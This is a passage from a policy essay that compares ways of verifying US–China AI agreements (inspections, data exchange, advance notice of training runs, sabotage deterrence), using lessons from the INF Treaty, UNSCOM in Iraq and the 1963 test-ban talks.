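|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably begins developing the missile |
| By 2008 | American intelligence sees activity that raises concerns |
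| Late 2011 | The administration begins telling members of Congress |
| 2013 | It raises the matter with Russia, which denies a violation |
| July 2014 | It accuses Russia publicly |
| By 2015 | Russia completes its flight tests |
| December 2016 | Russia apparently deploys the missile |
| December 2017 | The United States announces economic measures and research on a missile of its own |
| February 2019 | It suspends its participation and gives notice of withdrawal |
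| August 2019 | The treaty ends |

Intelligence gave warning of the missile about eight years before Russia deployed it, early enough for almost any response. But Russia kept the missile, so the United States never denied Russia the benefit of the violation.

The treaty slowed the American response in two ways. It barred the United States from testing or deploying similar missiles on land, though it allowed research and missiles on ships and aircraft. Officials also held back because they wanted to preserve the treaty. A 2014 Carnegie Endowment publication argued that leaving would damage American and allied security, and recommended a proportionate response that would deny Russia any benefit. The Obama administration, and at first the Trump administration, tried to bring Russia back into compliance.

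Most of the delay was still a choice, because the United States could have suspended its participation soon after July 2014, as it eventually did in 2019. Waiting also seems to have done the United States little harm in Europe. Defense Secretary James Mattis said in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage, and NATO said in June 2019 that it did not intend to deploy new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. The treaty was more of a handicap in Asia, because it did not bind China.

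Without the treaty, Russia could have tested the missile openly and probably deployed it sooner. American analysts would have understood the tests more easily, but their government would have had no violation to protest. The treaty gave the allies a rule to judge the evidence against, and by 2019 all of them agreed that Russia had broken the treaty, according to NATO (2019). The treaty probably both helped the United States build a united case against Russia and gave it a reason to postpone acting on that case.

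A delay like that would ruin an AI agreement like the one Gan describes. The INF Treaty ended 11 years after the first American concerns, while Gan's countries have seven to 12 months to detect a violation and respond. The treaty's six-month notice period alone would be too long. If A had to wait six months after a finding before restarting, the agreement would work only if B needed at least 6.9 + 6 = 12.9 months to catch up, and B needs only 12 even on the first day.

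An AI agreement should therefore let a party suspend its obligations quickly, and specify in advance what evidence justifies doing so. An easy exit gives a government that is tired of the agreement an excuse to leave, and makes a false alarm more dangerous. Negotiators could reduce that risk by requiring, as a first step, a challenge inspection within days. If the other side refused the inspection, the accuser could resume some of its paused work while the two governments argued about the rest.

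## Agreements with less inspection, and relying on intelligence alone

If state A had the right to inspect suspected sites within days, it could check an alarm while it still had time to respond. But state B would have to let foreigners into any building A named, including military ones. Few governments accept that, so the agreement on offer usually has weaker checks than each side would like to impose on the other.

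### How much access both sides can accept

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why two rivals so often fail to limit their arms, when arming is expensive and both would gain by agreeing to the same balance of power with fewer weapons. They think fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, can't be the whole answer, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

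Their explanation is that inspectors learn more than whether the other side is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack it. The checks therefore have to make cheating risky enough that B complies, without revealing so much that A would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

The minimum amount of checking depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Suppose that secret arming costs B an amount k in each period and succeeds with probability λ, and that success is worth G more to B than being caught. The agreement saves the two sides a total of S, which A can offer B as a reward for complying. B loses the reward if A detects the work, which happens with probability τ, or if the work succeeds and becomes obvious. If future payoffs count as much as present ones, an agreement is possible when

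(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

With invented values of 10 for S, 50 for G, 1 for k and 10 per cent for λ, τ must be at least 33 per cent. Suppose A has a 20 per cent chance of detecting a violation with its own intelligence alone, 40 per cent if it can also visit listed sites, and 90 per cent if it can enter every building. If B accepts visits to listed sites but not access to every building, the two can still agree, because 40 per cent is above the minimum.

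If B could arm faster, so that λ were 20 per cent, the minimum τ would rise to 88 per cent. Only access everywhere would be enough, and B won't allow that, so there is no agreement that both sides would keep.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspectors learned nothing useful beyond whether B was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however fast B could arm. The checks would never need to be perfect, because B also gains from the agreement. Their model leaves out false alarms and treats the budget for inspections as negligible, but a real negotiation could fail because of false alarms or the cost of monitoring. In Gan's example, the cost of monitoring ends cooperation.

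### What governments refused to show

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections. The ships took years to build, in yards that spies and journalists could watch. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors, since factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft and conscripts could quickly fill out an army.

Britain resisted such inspections because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. American officials worried about what Japan would learn of US defences in the Philippines. The powers never agreed on limits for air or land forces.

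A government may complain about spying only because it wants to keep its weapons, so such complaints deserve some suspicion. The British complaints are more believable because officials made them in confidential papers.

Washington and Moscow found ways around the problem during the Cold War. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I agreement succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made inspections unnecessary. For the INF Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The negotiators settled for more limited measures, including a sensor at a Soviet factory that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. American officials understood that Moscow could still hide some violations.

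Coe and Vaynman apply the same reasoning to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. Inspectors at the bases might have identified targets for a future attack, so Iran might never have signed an agreement that allowed them there. Critics called the omission a defect, but a critic who prefers a stricter agreement has to show that the other side would accept it.

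### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

Iraq had good reason to fear inspectors even after it stopped its weapons programmes. Its Special Security Office both concealed the programmes and protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors needed to investigate the office and search Saddam's palaces to be sure that the weapons work had ended, but what they learned could also help someone overthrow him, which the United States was trying to arrange. Coe and Vaynman cite captured recordings in which Saddam and his officials discuss this danger. Nearly every visit that Iraq obstructed involved such sites.

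Reports in early 1999 suggested the fear was justified. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* describes press accounts that the United States had used the work of UNSCOM, the UN inspection commission, to learn about Saddam's security services, and that this helped it choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. The Clinton administration confirmed that, at UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment to intercept the services' coded radio traffic. It passed on the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq for using the same organisations to guard its weapons and its leader.

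In March, The Washington Post published a more damaging report, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. It described how American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment for UNSCOM's remote cameras. UNSCOM didn't know about the antennas, which picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units that had nothing to do with the inspectors' task. A White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, and denied that it had used this intelligence to try to change the regime, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* He would not say whether UNSCOM had known.

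Coe and Vaynman go too far when they conclude that, without the conflict between openness and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the 2003 war. They report that Iraq planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended, which would have given it another reason to resist permanent inspectors.

An AI agreement could run into the same trouble over equipment. A power meter or network tap would be a foreign device inside one of B's most valuable buildings, much like the cameras in Iraq. B would want to take it apart to look for hidden antennas, and A would then want proof that B hadn't altered it.

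### Three inspections a year or seven

In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to send inspectors to some of the suspicious sites.

American negotiators first asked for 20 inspections a year. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, explain that the number came from the idea of sampling a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. The United States later lowered its request to between eight and ten, and by February 1963 to seven, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

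Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would accept no more than three inspections. He had returned to offering them in December 1962 partly because of a misunderstanding, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Soviet officials thought the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered to accept two to four inspections. Dean, who had spoken without an interpreter present, said he had mentioned eight to ten.

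For a rough calculation, suppose there are 100 unidentified tremors a year, some of them secret tests, and inspectors choose at random which ones to visit.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

In practice, inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious tremors, so their chances would have been better than this. Seven inspections were still a much stronger check than three on a programme of repeated tests, but neither was likely to catch an isolated test.

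The science was also less settled than the numbers made it seem. During the talks, new American data, which turned out to be misleading, seemed to show that telling tests from earthquakes was much harder than experts had thought. This made inspections look more necessary.

Khrushchev believed that more than three visits would amount to spying. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position". In July 1963 he withdrew even his offer of two or three visits. The three governments then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor without inspectors, and left underground tests legal.

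Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had used the comparative standard during the talks. He accepted that a ban with few inspections carried some risk, but thought having no ban was riskier for the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed with him about more than inspections, because they believed continued testing was essential to American superiority. If they were right, even perfect verification would not have made the ban worth accepting.

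### When better analysis makes agreement harder

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, takes the test-ban talks as a warning for AI. He argues that both figures, three and seven, were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. He expects the same argument over AI, further complicated because AI can help inspectors find cheating but can also work out secrets from the data they collect.

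Suppose inspectors receive only a weekly total of the chip-hours a site uses for declared training. A single total would reveal little, but a year of them might show how often the developer starts a large run and how often its chips fail. Good software might combine these totals with satellite pictures, job advertisements and records of chip deliveries to estimate when the next model will be ready. A could also keep the data and analyse it again years later with better software, so B would have to guess how much future systems could extract from it.

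B would probably respond by handing over less. A would then be less certain that B was complying, and opponents of the agreement could use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which would make B more worried about spying. Daley concludes that a technically better monitor can leave less room for agreement.

Better software could also make an agreement possible, even in the example where B arms fast, if it raised A's chance of detection through visits to listed sites from 40 to 90 per cent. Its overall effect depends on whether it improves detection faster than it exposes secrets, and Daley has no measurements of either.

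### Checks that reveal less

The INF sensor let inspectors check one fact about a missile while the rest of its design stayed secret. Computer scientists can attempt something similar with a zero-knowledge proof, a method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer might prove that a training run stayed below 10^26 operations without disclosing the model, the data or the code.

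Daley thinks such methods can limit what an inspector learns if their technical assumptions hold. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow checking tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement against a determined government. He would also let the inspected country verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

These methods would ease the trade-off most at declared sites, where the main secrets are in the computers. They would do little at a suspected site, because a proof covers only the chips that take part in it. Inspectors have to enter an undeclared building to find out whether it holds chips, and they will see whatever else is there.

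A neutral inspectorate could help by telling A only whether B was complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to trust it to report violations honestly and keep out spies. After UNSCOM, B could reasonably doubt that an inspectorate would keep out spies.

How well these approaches work also depends on how much military and civilian AI overlap. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how such overlap affects arms control. In Daley's summary, missiles in fixed silos are easy to recognise, while equipment for germ weapons is hard to tell from ordinary industrial equipment. He places large AI data centres somewhere between the two.

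Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic. They argue that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would be separate from the wider economy, so inspectors could check for it without seeing much else. That might be true of a separate government project, but it fits today's developers less well, since the chips that train their models can also run them for customers.

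### Exchanging information without limits

If full inspection is unacceptable, the two governments could agree to exchange information without limiting AI development. Senator Bond preferred a protocol of this kind to New START. An AI protocol might cover the locations of large data centres, the number of chips in them and serious accidents.

A July 2026 Carnegie Endowment publication argues that the United States and China would both benefit from sharing tests and safeguards for AI. The United States may lead in developing them, but Chinese researchers have been inventive with far less computing power and could make the next breakthrough. China also has four years' experience of regulating AI, including compulsory registration and testing of models. Officials could discuss that experience without exchanging much technical detail.

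Even safety research can reveal something useful to a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that cooperating on this research carries risks that governments need to weigh. For example, a test that measures a model's skill at cyberattack could also help a developer improve that skill.

Under an information exchange, A would not have to slow its own AI work, so a false report from B would do less harm than under a treaty with limits. But A would have less reason to believe the report. American confidence in Russia's New START data fell once inspections stopped, even though false figures would still have breached a binding treaty. A voluntary exchange would give B even less reason to be honest. B could leave its most important site off the list, and this would not be a breach unless the rules required a complete list.

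### Advance notice of large training runs

Daley's own example requires slightly more. The United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of computing before it began. They could train models as large as they liked, but an undeclared run above the threshold would break the agreement. Laboratories and data centres would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare these with lists of chips and ask for access if something didn't match.

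Suppose B has to give 30 days' notice of any run above 10^26 operations. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the run takes about 29 days, so A would have roughly two months' warning before the model was finished. If B gave no notice and A detected the run halfway through, A would have about two weeks. If A found out only afterwards, B might already have copied the model somewhere safe. Daley therefore wants checks during training and a fast procedure for challenges.

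B could keep a run just below the threshold, or improve an existing model by letting it use more computing on each answer, which doesn't require a new training run. It could also hide a larger run at an undeclared site. A would be in particular danger if it took the absence of a notice as proof that nothing was happening.

Each country would learn from the notices when the other expected to finish its next large model, which might help it plan calmly or encourage it to hurry. Daley thinks governments would accept the notices only if neither expected a short lead to become permanent. If a country did expect that and believed it was ahead, its notices would give its rival time to react. The United States is probably ahead, so it could be the harder country to persuade.

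### Intelligence backed by threats of sabotage

A government could also sign nothing, watch its rival with its own intelligence and threaten to disable any project that became too dangerous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that a state would interfere with a rival's project rather than let the rival build superintelligence and gain control over everyone else. It might start with covert action against training runs and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. They argue that this threat already exists and could discourage all sides from trying to gain such control.

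The name MAIM deliberately resembles mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everybody can see, but a government following MAIM has to act before its rival succeeds, so it needs to know how close the rival is.

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that intelligence can reliably track AI development. Analysts can observe chips and data centres, but not improvements in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Development might also be spread over many laboratories, or advance too quickly for analysts to follow.

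Errors in either direction could be disastrous. If American agencies missed a breakthrough, China might gain a lasting advantage. If they saw China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and mistook it for a race to superintelligence, Washington might attack a harmless project. Each government would also know that the other might attack by mistake, and so could be tempted to strike first.

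Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise some of this. They describe preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a well-defined technical task, but list watching a rival's AI projects among the "wicked problems" that have no clear solution.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor intelligence would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopted MAIM. They expect states to consider sabotage anyway, and propose making it less chaotic by having states agree on warning signals and start with limited measures. They also think states would have time to act after the main danger sign, fully automated AI research, because they say most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence, not the days or weeks that some critics fear.

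In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford objects that MAIM lacks a line as clear as a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without one. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat.

This is a reasonable answer about vague threats, but a government would still have to see when its rival had started automated AI research, which satellites can't show. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that security at most AI laboratories is poor enough for capable governments to break in. Poor security would help while it lasted, but a rival that feared sabotage would have a strong reason to improve it.

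Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a government can miss a secret project under any policy. But the harm from false alarms depends on what the government does next. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that B has a dangerous project in 20 cases out of 100, and that A's intelligence detects half of these and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless cases. A would then have ten correct alarms and eight false ones. If A responded to all 18 with sabotage, 44 per cent of its targets would be harmless projects. If inspectors could first clear six of the eight false alarms, that share would fall to 17 per cent.

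| Option | What each side learns | What each side gives away | Cover for a cheater | If intelligence is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits with full inspection | Which chips are at declared sites, some of their use, and what is inside suspected sites | Site layouts, equipment and possibly military or commercial secrets | Permitted work at inspected sites | A state may hold back while its rival advances, or end a working agreement |
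| Data exchange without limits | The rival's own figures, to compare with intelligence | Whatever it agrees to report | Little, because little is forbidden, though false figures can mislead | A missed project does less harm, because neither side has slowed down |
| Advance notice of large runs | When large declared runs will start and how big they are | Its development timetable and some data on chip use | Runs just below the threshold, or a missing notice that looks reassuring | A state may get no warning, or accuse its rival falsely |
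| Intelligence and threats of sabotage | What its spies and satellites can find | Nothing by consent, but its projects must stay open to attack | None from an agreement | A state may let its rival win, or attack a harmless project |

### Whether threats would lead to inspections

Hendrycks and Khoja don't want governments to rely on intelligence alone indefinitely. They expect the danger of sabotage to push rivals towards inspections, since both would prefer checks to constant fear of attack. The threat of sabotage would also help enforce an agreement, because each side could disable a project that broke it.

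Iraq's experience suggests the opposite. Saddam resisted inspectors most strongly at the places where they could learn how to remove him, at a time when the United States was trying to remove him. If A openly planned to sabotage B's data centres, it could use a list of their locations, power supplies and weak points to choose targets. B would have more reason to hide these details, and A would find it harder to persuade B that inspectors were there only to inspect.

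But Iraq couldn't threaten the United States in return. China and the United States could each damage the other's AI industry, so each might accept being exposed if its rival was equally exposed. Washington and Moscow accepted this when they exchanged the locations of their nuclear bases, but they also had submarines that could survive an attack. A country whose strength depended mainly on its data centres might be less willing to disclose their locations.
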